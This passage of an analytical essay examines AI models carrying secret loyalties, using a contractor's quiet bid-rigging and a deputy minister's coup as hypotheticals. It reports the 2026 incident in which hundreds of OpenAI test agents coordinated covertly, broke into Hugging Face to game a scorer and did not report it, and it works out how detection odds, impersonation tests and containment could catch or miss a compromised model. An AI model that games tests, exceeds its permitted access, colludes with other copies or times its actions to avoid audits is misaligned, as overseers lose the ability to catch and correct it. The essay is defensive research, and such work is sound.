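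Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, from three secrets that came out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. His lowest estimate was about four in a million. Even at that rate, a faked moon landing that required the silence of 411,000 people would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure in under four years. To keep the chance of exposure over five years below 5 per cent, a plot could include no more than about 2,500 people.

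Critics of the model object to how Grimes chose and counted his cases. All three conspiracies were exposed, so the sample leaves out any that are still secret, which would make p too high. He also counted very large workforces, most of whose members presumably had nothing to reveal, which would make p too low. It is hard to say which error is larger. The formula also gives odd results at the extremes. Because r can never exceed 1, a conspiracy of a billion people would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. Five people would have about a one in 25,000 chance of exposure over two years, which may be too low.

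The general relationships in Grimes's model are more useful than its numerical estimates. A plot becomes more likely to be exposed with each added person and each added year. A compromised AI model lets the principal add copies without adding people. Copies will not quarrel with other conspirators over government posts or tell their families about the plot. A false activation can still expose the principal, but copies do not fail independently, so Grimes's calculation no longer applies.

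Some people will probably still know about the plot. Planting the loyalty may have taken a team, and the deputy minister also needs a few officers and someone to read the announcement, unless machines already do those jobs. Forethought expects that advanced AI could eventually replace even a coup's supporters. For now, the contractor has the advantage, because he may not need to tell anyone else once the loyalty is in place.

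### One signal and many actions

One signal may be enough to start a mass activation, but the copies must still coordinate their actions. The deputy minister can't rehearse that coordination in the ministries, and the copies he hopes to use may not all be the same model. The finance ministry might run last year's version, from before the loyalty was planted. The army may keep its copies on a network with no outside connection, where a public signal can't reach them. Any office that uses another supplier's model will carry on as usual.

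A copy of the model that isn't part of the plot can undo it by doing its normal work. Suppose a copy loyal to the deputy minister locks the interior minister out of her account. She contacts the help desk, where an older version of the model confirms her identity and restores her access. Neither copy has malfunctioned, but the lockout has failed and the interior minister is angry.

Loyal copies can also get in one another's way, for example by ordering the same regiment to different places. To avoid this, the deputy minister could write a detailed plan into the model, but the plan would become outdated. He could let the copies consult one another, but that takes time and creates messages that others might read. He could also give orders himself, but he can't speak to 1,000 copies individually in an hour, so he would need some of them to direct the rest.

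The contractor needs very little coordination, because his three posts never have to act in the same hour and their output only has to be roughly consistent. If the summary of bids praises him for being cheap while the briefing to the minister justifies his higher price, someone may become suspicious.

His difficulty is choosing which bids to influence, telling the copies, and finding out what happened. One instruction a month to each post would add up to 72 instructions over two years. Each has to reach the office through a document or conversation that the ministry may well store, and an investigator who finds one can search for others like it. Any reports back to him create more records.

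An attacker who wants compromised models to steer government contracts to him can communicate less with them. If the government publishes the winners, he can learn the results without a report from the model, though he won't know whether the model influenced them. A model that judges for itself what would help him needs fewer instructions, but it may win him a contract for something he has never built.

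### How a loyal model recognises its principal

Any principal who wants to give a model new orders has to be recognisable to it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives two reasons. The principal's interests change, and the model may be uncertain about them to begin with, so it needs a way to learn what they are. The model also has to identify the principal's instructions if it treats them differently from everyone else's.

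The essay suggests that a model might recognize its principal by a password, by a fact that only the principal should know, or by clues in the way a message is written. Defenders can use any of these to impersonate the principal and watch what the model does.

In the simplest version, a tester makes the same harmful request under many names and checks whether the model is unusually willing to help one of them. The list of plausible principals is short enough to make this practical. According to the essay, a competent attacker would have trained the model to ignore crude impersonations, such as a message that simply announces its author, so the impersonation has to be realistic. Testers can also check whether the model represents one candidate differently from other people internally, for instance whether signals associated with authority or deference respond to his name. The essay presents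 these as ideas that might not work without further development.

A positive result would be valuable because it would suggest both that the model is loyal to someone and who that is. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because if the model waits for a password that the testers don't have, they could impersonate the deputy minister perfectly in every other respect and see nothing unusual.

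Impersonation threatens some plots more than others. A model that carries out a fixed act on a fixed date doesn't have to recognise anybody, so there is nobody to impersonate. But if the deputy minister wants to direct events after nine o'clock, the copies have to accept his orders while hundreds of people are trying to work out what is going on, and one of those people might send orders in his name. The contractor may rarely or never send his copies instructions, but if he sends 72, each one gives an investigator an example to imitate.

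The principal also has to decide whether the model is loyal to a person, an organisation or a role, all of which the essay allows for. If the copies serve whoever is deputy minister, a reshuffle before the coup would give the next deputy minister control of the plot. Copies loyal to the contractor's company may stay loyal to it after a rival buys it.

A model that can identify its principal may still be unable to determine what he wants. The essay asks whether such a model should follow his instructions or promote his interests, and whether it should serve the man who planted the loyalty or the man he has since become. It also argues that a model that served his interests would avoid acts he would condemn. The contractor can tolerate some variation among copies on these points, since a slightly timid briefing does him little harm, but the deputy minister needs the copies to agree. If some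 lock out the finance minister and others leave her alone because she is his oldest friend, his government will be divided from its first day.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had ordered them to. OpenAI was running the agents internally to test their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. No hidden principal was involved, and in its technical report OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. Even so, the case is the best evidence on how many copies of a model can act together outside a laboratory exercise.

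The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

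The agents had a common problem because part of the test was probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Unable to solve them honestly, the agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

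The agents had also misunderstood the scorer. Early on, they worked out how to produce the answers that the test required, but they did not use them because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round an obstacle that did not exist. Sharing information helped the agents act together, but it did not prevent this shared mistake.

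#### How the agents came to act together

Recruitment was very fast by human standards. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent showed on 11 July that it could read files from a Hugging Face server, participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent. The 90 per cent figure comes from the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours. The great majority of agents in the test never used the board, so this figure does not show that nine in ten copies of a model will join whatever the others are doing.

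Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 25 as having an assignment from another agent or following a division of labour. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, a shared aim brought in more agents than orders did.

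The agents' rush to join the attack looks a little like one of Singh's coups. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But unlike soldiers in a coup, the agents did not risk being shot for choosing the wrong side, and many had little chance of passing the test anyway.

Very few agents held back. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused outright to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered reporting the behaviour to humans or anyone else outside the board, but none did so. Some said reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Grimes would expect the danger to a human plot of 700 people to come from somebody talking, but no agent reported this one. This should worry a ministry that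 hopes one honest copy will expose the others.

The agents also made sacrifices that human plotters might have refused. Several ran experiments that were likely to end their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Other agents pressed them to keep their promises. The researchers saw little sign of free-riding, a common problem in human groups.

#### Where coordination broke down

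No one had designed the board, so the agents had to invent their own rules. They divided the work into teams, and one agent became an important coordinator, issuing about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents could veto a proposal or ask others to hold off. In a group that was engaged in hacking at the time, one agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea after another agent in the group vetoed it as social engineering.

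The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, heard nothing and went ahead. Another asked everyone to leave some shared files alone and later found that somebody had changed them. The deputy minister would have to deal with ordinary teamwork failures like these during a coup.

On 13 July, an agent confused two names, posted a message as somebody else and set off an action by mistake. Anyone could post under any name, so within hours some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which let others check that the same author had written them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check these signatures, and the board received 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A loyal model that must recognise its principal faces the same problem of verifying who wrote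 a message.

The group also depended heavily on a few members. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. All eleven agents they had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day, and activity fell sharply.

This only partly supports the deputy minister's plan. Copies of a model can organise themselves without a commander, and copies that served one principal would start with a shared aim. But he has allowed an hour, and the agents took more than two days to get from their first message on the main board to the break-in. They argued, waited and misunderstood one another along the way.

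#### How long it went unnoticed

OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent looking for a missing file left a note asking whether anyone else had it. The company did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, 69 days later. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes OpenAI as completely oblivious for most of the two months before the attack.

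OpenAI's own timeline suggests that people saw several parts of the problem but did not connect them. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and some forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

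On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software store. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline and rebuilt it. The incident-response leaders did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating on a large scale. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI searched further only after another internal alarm on 19 July, and then found Hugging Face's stolen credentials among the agents' files.

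None of these agents had a principal telling them to stay hidden, and Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about how to avoid human detection. The agents wrote openly to one another in a place that OpenAI controlled. If behaviour like that can last for 69 days, a principal who took care to hide it might keep it going for longer. But OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's own assessment, made with hindsight, is that its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

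The independent evidence has limits too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They could not examine the messages from May or assess how well OpenAI had investigated. They had six days on site and more material than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable.

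The agents' messages outlasted many of the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that the earlier ones had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. The later model could continue the earlier one's work even though nobody had passed a loyalty on to it. Similarly, if a copy in one of the contractor's three offices leaves notes for the others, an auditor or copies he never meant to involve may find them.

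## The chance of catching a few copies used quietly over time

The contractor uses only three copies at a time, but his risk of getting caught depends mainly on how often they act for him, because every biased summary or briefing gives somebody another chance to notice. One copy that writes 100 biased documents exposes him about as much as 100 copies that write one each.

### How small chances add up

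Let q be the detection probability per action, the chance that somebody examines a harmful action and recognises it as harmful. If reviewers read 5 per cent of a ministry's documents and recognise one in ten of the biased ones they read, q is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent. Each biased document then has a 99.5 per cent chance of going undetected. If detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one of n harmful actions is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

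At this rate, the chance of catching at least one action is about 10 per cent after 20 actions, 50 per cent after 139 and 90 per cent after 460. In the earlier example, the contractor bids for 40 contracts over two years. If each of his three posts produces one biased document per bid, he takes 120 actions, and the chance of catching at least one is 45 per cent. Even a review that misses 199 out of 200 harmful acts can therefore be a serious threat to someone who keeps acting. The figures are invented, since nobody has measured q for a compromised model in a real office.

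The copies the contractor isn't using add to his risk. Even at a false-activation rate of one in ten million conversations, a model that holds a million conversations a day would activate by accident about 73 times in two years. If reviewers were as likely to catch those accidents as the deliberate acts, there would be 193 events that could expose him instead of 120, and the chance of at least one being caught would rise to 62 per cent.

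In practice q will vary between documents. If an auditor reads one of the 120 documents line by line and has a 20 per cent chance of recognising the bias, the overall chance of detection rises from 45 to 56 per cent. Ordinary review of about 45 further documents would raise it by the same amount. The contractor therefore has reason to keep his posts away from anything that auditors are likely to read closely, so a ministry would benefit from making its close audits hard to predict.

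The assumption of independence is doubtful too. A reviewer who accepts the first biased briefing may accept the next 30 for the same reason, which makes a catch less likely than the formula implies. But a reviewer who has read ten briefings that all favour one company may notice a pattern that no single briefing would reveal.

In the worst case, the reviewers could read everything and still see nothing wrong. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they cannot recognise the behaviour at all, the chance of catching the copies becomes 0.7 × [1 − (1 − q)^n]. This chance never exceeds 70 per cent, however many times the copies act, and it takes 250 actions instead of 139 to reach 50 per cent.

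If a principal in this position takes 460 actions and nobody catches him, his estimate of the probability that the reviewers can't detect the behaviour rises from 30 to 81 per cent, and he can reasonably become bolder. The ministry can't draw the same conclusion because it doesn't know that the actions took place.

### Tracing a catch to the model

Catching a bad output may not expose the model behind it. An official who notices that a summary is too favourable to the contractor may correct it and blame poor drafting. Suppose that only one catch in five leads anybody to the model, and people file the rest as ordinary faults. The chance of a traced catch is then 0.1 per cent per action, and the chance of at least one reaches 50 per cent after about 693 actions. At 60 actions a year, that would take the contractor more than 11 years.

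Over his actual two years, the chance of a traced catch is about 11 per cent. It falls to about 8 per cent when we also allow for the 30 per cent chance that reviewers can't recognise the behaviour. Before these two allowances, the same plot seemed to have a nearly 50 per cent chance of producing a catch.

The chances of examining, recognising and tracing an action multiply, so tracing every recognised action instead of one in five would help about as much as reading five times as many documents. It would probably take less work, because only documents that someone already thinks are wrong need tracing.

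To trace a biased summary to a compromised model, investigators have to rule out other causes. An official may have written a standing instruction that favours the contractor. A bidder may have hidden an instruction in a document that the model read. The model may also have made an ordinary mistake.

Investigators can separate these by changing one thing at a time. They first repeat the request with the copy's full original input, since any part of it may belong to the trigger. If the bias recurs, they replace the contractor's name with a rival's. They then try plain instructions, a clean set of documents and finally a model from another developer. If the bias stays tied to the contractor's name under plain instructions and with clean documents, but disappears with the other developer's model, the weights are the most likely source.

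One clean result proves little, because a model's answers vary by chance. If the behaviour appears 70 per cent of the time when its condition holds, as in Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, a single repeat has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. Five repeats would all miss it about once in 400 attempts. But even many repeats may find nothing if the ministry has thrown away the one document that served as the trigger, because the condition would no longer hold.

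Tracing a bias to the weights also leaves open whether anybody intended it, as with Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions.

### Harm that looks like ordinary error

Some harmful acts look like ordinary mistakes. The compromised coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical scenario plants flaws that honest programmers and honest models also produce, for example in the code that checks who may log in. An engineer can find and repair such a flaw with no reason to suspect anyone, so the only remaining sign is that these flaws appear slightly more often than usual.

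Suppose a clean agent puts a serious bug in 2 per cent of its code samples and the compromised one does so in 2.5 per cent. The standard formula for the number of samples needed from each agent is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two bug rates, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how much error the investigators will accept. The usual choice is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the agents are really the same, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference when it exists. This makes z₁ 1.96 and z₂ 0.84, and n comes to about 13,800 samples per group. If an engineer needed an hour to check each sample, the two groups together would take about 15 years of full-time work. A large company could manage that with a team.

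But the agent in the scenario adds flaws only when it recognises American software. Suppose the bug rate rises in only 1 per cent of the contexts in which the agent works, and the investigators pool samples from all of them. The overall rate then goes from 2 per cent to 2.005 per cent. The difference is 100 times smaller, and because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the investigators need nearly 10,000 times as many samples, or about 123 million per group.

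If the investigators examine the affected 1 per cent separately, they still need only 13,800 samples per group. Even if they had to sample all the agent's code and discard 99 per cent of it, 1.4 million samples per group would be enough. Comparing code within the right subgroup therefore matters far more than checking more code.

Investigators may not know which subgroup of code is affected. If they divide the code into 100 subgroups and test each at the 5 per cent level, about five will look suspicious by chance even when the agent is clean. A stricter standard for each test solves that but requires roughly 33,000 samples per subgroup, or 3.3 million for each agent, which is still far less than 123 million. This approach works only if one of the subgroups roughly matches the hidden condition. If the agent responds to the customer but investigators sort code by programming language, they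 will again mix affected and unaffected samples.

A fair comparison also needs a clean agent, which may be hard to find. Last year's version might contain the same loyalty, and another company's agent might have a different normal rate of bugs. The investigators can avoid both problems by giving the suspect agent the same task twice, once with signs that the code is American and once without. In the scenario, these signs include the style of comments and the names that federal contractors use in their code. A developer could run the same comparison before release, if it thought of the right signs.

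Consistent with this arithmetic, Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political bias towards one government the least worrying kind of tampering, partly because it appears everywhere and evaluators can find it by asking political questions repeatedly. Such questions would not reveal a bias confined to one narrow context.

The contractor's own results are even less likely to expose him. If his chance of winning each bid rises from 25 to 30 per cent, an investigator would need about 1,250 contracts in each group to establish the difference. He bids for 20 a year, so collecting the evidence would take more than 60 years. The ministry can do much better by rerunning its model on his 40 old bids with the companies' names swapped. It can repeat this as often as it likes, though it would learn less from thousands of reruns of 40 bids than from thousands of different bids.

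### What happened with compromised software

Attackers have already done something similar with ordinary software. In three well-documented cases, they tampered with a program that many people trusted, let the maker distribute it, and then used only a small number of the affected machines.

#### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that organisations use to manage their computer networks. It had roughly 33,000 Orion customers, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2020). The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) says that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service put malicious code into Orion updates that customers could download from late March to early June 2020. The code stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation, then gathered information about the system that helped the attackers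 decide whether to go further.

Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered SolarWinds update, but the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100, including nine federal agencies. SolarWinds says the larger number counts downloads, and that some of those customers never installed the update while others installed it on servers without internet access, where the code could not contact its operators. The company based its estimate of fewer than 100 partly on a sample of internet address look-ups, so the figure isn't an exact count.

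The attackers chose espionage, though GAO notes that their access to federal networks would have let them carry out far more destructive operations. They had an option similar to the deputy minister's but acted more like the contractor.

The campaign lasted about eight and a half months, from the first tampered update to public exposure on 13 December. GAO says a cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November. FireEye, which investigates intrusions for others, announced an intrusion into its own network five days before SolarWinds disclosed the tampering.

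At least two other organisations had noticed something much earlier. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) relays a WIRED magazine report that in late May 2020 the US Justice Department spotted unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion. The department brought in Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant. The investigators also asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers could find no weakness in their code, according to ReversingLabs, a security company that relays the same report. The department bought the software in August.

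The engineers may have been looking in the wrong place. SolarWinds later found that the attackers had inserted their code during the automated process that turned source code into a finished product, without changing the stored source code itself.

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, made the other early catch. Its research group, Unit 42, says the company's defences blocked an attempt to run malicious code on its Orion server on 5 October. Staff isolated the server, investigated and told SolarWinds. Staff thought the attempt was "an isolated incident" until SolarWinds made its announcement ten weeks later.

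Only the last of these three known catches exposed the campaign. That makes the assumption that one catch in five is traced look reasonable but doesn't confirm it, because other organisations may have noticed something odd and never told anyone. The Justice Department case is particularly discouraging because the department suspected the right product and asked its maker, and the inquiry still failed.

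#### CCleaner, 2017

CCleaner removes unneeded files from personal computers. Avast, which owns the program, describes an attack on it in *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018). Attackers got into the computer that built the program some time between 11 March and 4 July 2017, shortly before Avast bought the company that made it. Customers downloaded the altered version 2.27 million times. It collected basic information from their machines, and the attackers sent a second piece of malicious software to 40 computers, about one for every 57,000 downloads, all at technology and telecommunications companies. An early report by Avast (2017) had counted only 20 machines in eight organisations.

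The tampered CCleaner installer was available for four weeks, from 15 August to 12 September. On 13 September, Cisco Talos (2017), Cisco's security research group, was testing a new detection tool with customers when the tool flagged it. Another firm, Morphisec, found the problem independently. The file carried the maker's valid digital signature, and only one of 64 antivirus programs recognised it as malicious at the time of Cisco's report.

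Cisco caught the version that everybody received, without needing to find any of the 40 selected machines. The attackers may have chosen their targets carefully, but their software first ran on millions of other computers, whose owners all had a chance to notice it.

#### ShadowHammer, discovered in 2019

In Operation ShadowHammer, the attackers tampered with a program that installs updates on ASUS computers. Kaspersky (2019), the security company that found the operation, estimated that it might have affected more than a million people between at least June and November 2018. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for the EU's institutions, put the number of potentially affected computers at around 500,000 in its *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019). INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports more than 57,000 confirmed cases in *ASUS tool infected by Operation ShadowHammer*.

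The tampered program checked each computer's network address against a built-in list. Kaspersky identified more than 600 addresses on these lists. If a computer was on the list, it downloaded further malicious code. Otherwise, the tampering produced no network activity. Kaspersky later explained that at least one address was shared by all users of a kind of virtual device, so there may have been more targets than addresses.

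Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) dates the discovery to the end of January 2019, when researchers examined program files from the manufacturer's official domain. By then the operation was at least seven months old, and its last known activity was about two months earlier. Kaspersky attributes the delay to the fact that the malware stayed silent on computers that weren't on its list.

The contrast with CCleaner supports that explanation. CCleaner's malicious code contacted its operators from ordinary customers' machines, and researchers found it within a month, though Cisco happened to be testing a new tool at the time. The SolarWinds code was active on far more machines than the attackers wanted to exploit, yet it went undiscovered for longer than ShadowHammer. Staying silent on unselected machines probably helps an attacker, but luck and the quality of the search clearly matter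 too.

In all three cases, somebody other than the maker found the tampering. There are few similar cases to compare them with. Google's threat-intelligence group says that attacks on a maker's own code or updates remain rare, even as malicious packages in open-source software have multiplied. The public record also omits any campaign that has succeeded in staying hidden. It doesn't give a value for q either, because nobody knows how many separate actions the attackers took.

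### How AI models differ from compromised software

The software attacks produced signs that a biased model may not. The Justice Department noticed strange traffic, and Palo Alto Networks blocked an unfamiliar program. When one of the contractor's copies writes a biased briefing, the briefing goes to the minister by the usual route, and the copy doesn't need to send anything else out. A model that steals data would have to send it somewhere, so the software cases are a better guide to data theft than to quiet favouritism.

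Once found, compromised software is also easier to understand than a compromised model. Kaspersky's researchers could extract the list of targeted addresses from the ASUS program, but nobody can currently read a list of favoured companies out of a model's weights in the same way. As Banerjee and Aarne point out, a model learns its behaviour from data, so poisoned data leaves no altered line of code for a security tool to flag. Engineers at SolarWinds failed to find a flaw in ordinary code, and a model's developer may find the search harder.

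Digital signatures have similar weaknesses for ordinary software and AI models. The altered version of CCleaner carried a valid signature, probably because the attackers tampered with the product before it was signed. The ShadowHammer attackers signed their altered program with certificates stolen from ASUS. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing a model's weights at each stage of development to prevent substitution. This would expose a swapped model unless the attacker had also stolen the signing key. But if somebody planted the loyalty through the training data, the developer would itself sign the compromised weights.

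Other differences help the defender. The ASUS program looked for an exact match between an address and a list, whereas a model may respond to half a name or to a situation that resembles the right one. Dormant copies of a model may therefore reveal more than dormant copies of the ASUS program did.

The developer may also be able to see more of how its model is used than SolarWinds could with Orion. Each Orion customer ran the software on its own servers, and GAO found that agencies had preserved their data unevenly, which limited investigators' evidence. Many customers use AI models on the developer's computers, so the developer could in principle compare the model's behavior across thousands of offices, though it may not be allowed to look at their documents. A ministry that runs the model on its own machines will have to do this monitoring itself.

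### What one traced catch exposes

On the day SolarWinds announced the tampering, the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down every server running an affected version of Orion, whether or not the attackers had used that server.

After the announcement, people also knew what to look for, so information that had looked harmless for months became useful. Palo Alto Networks now understood what it had blocked in October. Unit 42 searched its old logs for requests to an internet domain the attackers had used and found some in every month from April to November. More than 600 companies asked for its emergency assessment in the first four days.

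Something similar would happen to the contractor. While he is unsuspected, each biased document has a 0.5 per cent chance of giving him away. Once one is caught and traced to him, investigators can read all of his documents, provided the ministry has kept them. Even if they recognise only one biased document in 20, they have a 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one more across 120 documents.

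The exposure extends well beyond his three posts. An investigator with one compromised copy of a model has the weights of every copy of that version, and can test them against the instructions of any office. In ShadowHammer, by contrast, Kaspersky found more than 230 versions of the tampered program with different lists of targets, so a researcher with one version could see only part of the operation. Other customers and governments will also have reason to distrust the model, and the principal may lose any later mass use of it as well as the quiet use.

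Suspicion may also spread to other models. When Kaspersky searched for malware similar to ShadowHammer, it found very similar backdoors in software from three other companies in Asia. A developer that finds a loyalty in one model would have to examine any later model that started from the same weights or that the compromised copies helped train.

Withdrawing the model does not undo its work. GAO warns that the SolarWinds attackers may have kept undiscovered access to some networks, even though federal agencies had a degree of confidence that they were gone. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical scenario, after the discovery nobody can tell the sound code from the poisoned code, so the American government and companies effectively rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch while Chinese AI and software companies gain a larger share of the world market. A principal who wants to harm a country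 may therefore benefit from exposure as well as secrecy. The contractor would not benefit from exposure, because his name is on every contract he won and the ministry can look for ways to cancel them.

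## Whether a mass activation can be stopped once it is seen

The contractor is safe as long as nobody notices what his copies are doing, but the deputy minister's copies will almost certainly be noticed. If 1,000 copies each take one harmful action, and reviewers have the same 0.5 per cent chance of catching each action as before, the chance that they catch at least one is above 99 per cent. Locked accounts are also much easier to spot than a slanted summary. The outcome therefore depends on whether people can stop the copies before the harm is complete.

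Containment time runs from the first harmful action until the affected instances have stopped. In that time, people have to recognise that the model is causing the trouble, decide to stop it, and then stop the instances. They succeed only if they finish before the harm is done.

### An hour to contain a coup

Suppose officials need 10 minutes to recognise the problem, 45 minutes to decide what to do, and 5 minutes to stop the 95 per cent of copies that run on the developer's computers. These invented figures add up to an hour.

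If the deputy minister needs 30 minutes to lock out his rivals and announce a new government, he finishes while the officials are still arguing. If he needs six hours, he loses 950 of his 1,000 copies after one hour. He keeps the 50 that run on the ministries' own machines, which the developer can't reach.

Those 50 copies may or may not be enough, depending on whether the job needs particular copies. If any copy can do any part of the work, a job that takes 1,000 copies six hours requires 6,000 copy-hours. The copies finish 1,000 of those in the first hour, and the remaining 50 would need another 100 hours to do the rest. That is about four days, which is plenty of time to send someone to unplug them. But sensitive offices have the most reason to run a model on their own machines, so the 50 may include the copies at army headquarters. If those are the copies the deputy minister needs, stopping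 the other 950 will barely slow him down.

Deciding takes 45 minutes of the hour. If the officials could decide in 10 minutes, they would stop the hosted copies after 25 minutes, just in time to interrupt even the 30-minute plot. A faster off switch could save at most 5 minutes.

### How quickly two AI companies reversed a change

Two incidents in the spring of 2025 give some idea of how long containment takes in practice. In both, a change reached every user of an AI service, and the company then reversed it.

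On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user had wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, by Platformer's account, and many were deleted. xAI gave no public explanation until late the next day, when it said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May.

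The person responsible changed replies across the service with one edit to the shared instructions, without altering the model's weights. xAI could remove the problem by reversing the edit. A loyalty in the weights would be harder to remove, because the developer would need an older version of the model that it knew to be clean.

OpenAI's problem was an accident of training. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

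| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | OpenAI released the update to users |
| Sunday 27 April | The company was sure that something was wrong |
| Late that night | It changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | It began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o for free users first. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was complete and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025).

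Although ChatGPT had about 500 million users, OpenAI took two days after the release to be sure of the problem. Before the release, a few expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the model did well on standard tests and the users who tried it liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

Both companies took much longer than an hour, though neither was facing a coup. OpenAI spent a day on the rollback partly to keep the service stable, and it could presumably have cut off access much faster by taking ChatGPT offline for everyone. A government would face the same choice between stopping the model quickly and replacing it carefully, so its plans need a separate time for each.

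The companies also faced no known resistance to either repair, an advantage that the deputy minister's opponents might lack. OpenAI could reduce the flattery by giving the model a new instruction, which it more or less followed, but a model that secretly served somebody else might not follow such an instruction.

### Recognising an attack

At five past nine, the interior minister can't log in. She and the help desk will probably assume the system is down, because outages are much more common than coups. If the help desk asks another copy of the model, it may get the same reassuring explanation as every other office. The delay in recognizing the coup could easily grow from ten minutes to an hour.

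OpenAI had this difficulty during the Hugging Face incident, when staff repaired the software store that its agents had crashed but missed what the agents had been doing.

People can also mistake an accident for an attack. When computers around the world crashed on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, the security company responsible, had to assure the public that it was not a cyberattack. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, could be mistaken for ordinary criminal software because it demanded a ransom, but researchers soon concluded that victims who paid could not get their files back.

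A ministry can disconnect the model from the login system and put people in charge of urgent requests before it knows whether it is facing a coup or a bad update. This would add little disruption during a real outage, when logins are already failing, but much more if the model were working well everywhere else.

### Deciding to stop it

Officials will hesitate because a mistaken shutdown does harm too. Suppose pausing the model for an hour costs a government $1 million and a successful coup would do $1 billion worth of harm. If a pause would certainly defeat the coup, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a coup is above one in 1,000. But nearly all the pauses under this rule would be false alarms. After the tenth, officials would probably start waiting for better evidence, which is what the deputy minister wants.

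The principal may also be the person whose permission is needed to stop the activation. If he runs the government's computer systems, 45 minutes is optimistic, since he can ask for another report, call a meeting or not answer his phone. The same problem arises if he is an executive at the company that built the model, the kind of principal Forethought considers most likely. An engineer there who sees what is happening may then need his permission to stop it.

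A government can make some of the decision in advance. It could agree, for instance, that if the model refuses orders in two ministries at once, the duty officer must pause it without asking anyone. Such a rule takes the deputy minister out of the decision, provided he did not write the rule or appoint the duty officer.

### Copies that the supplier cannot reach

The 5 per cent of copies on the ministries' own machines raise the question of whether a supplier can change or disable a model that a customer is already running. That question has gone to court in the United States.

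The dispute began when the defence department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

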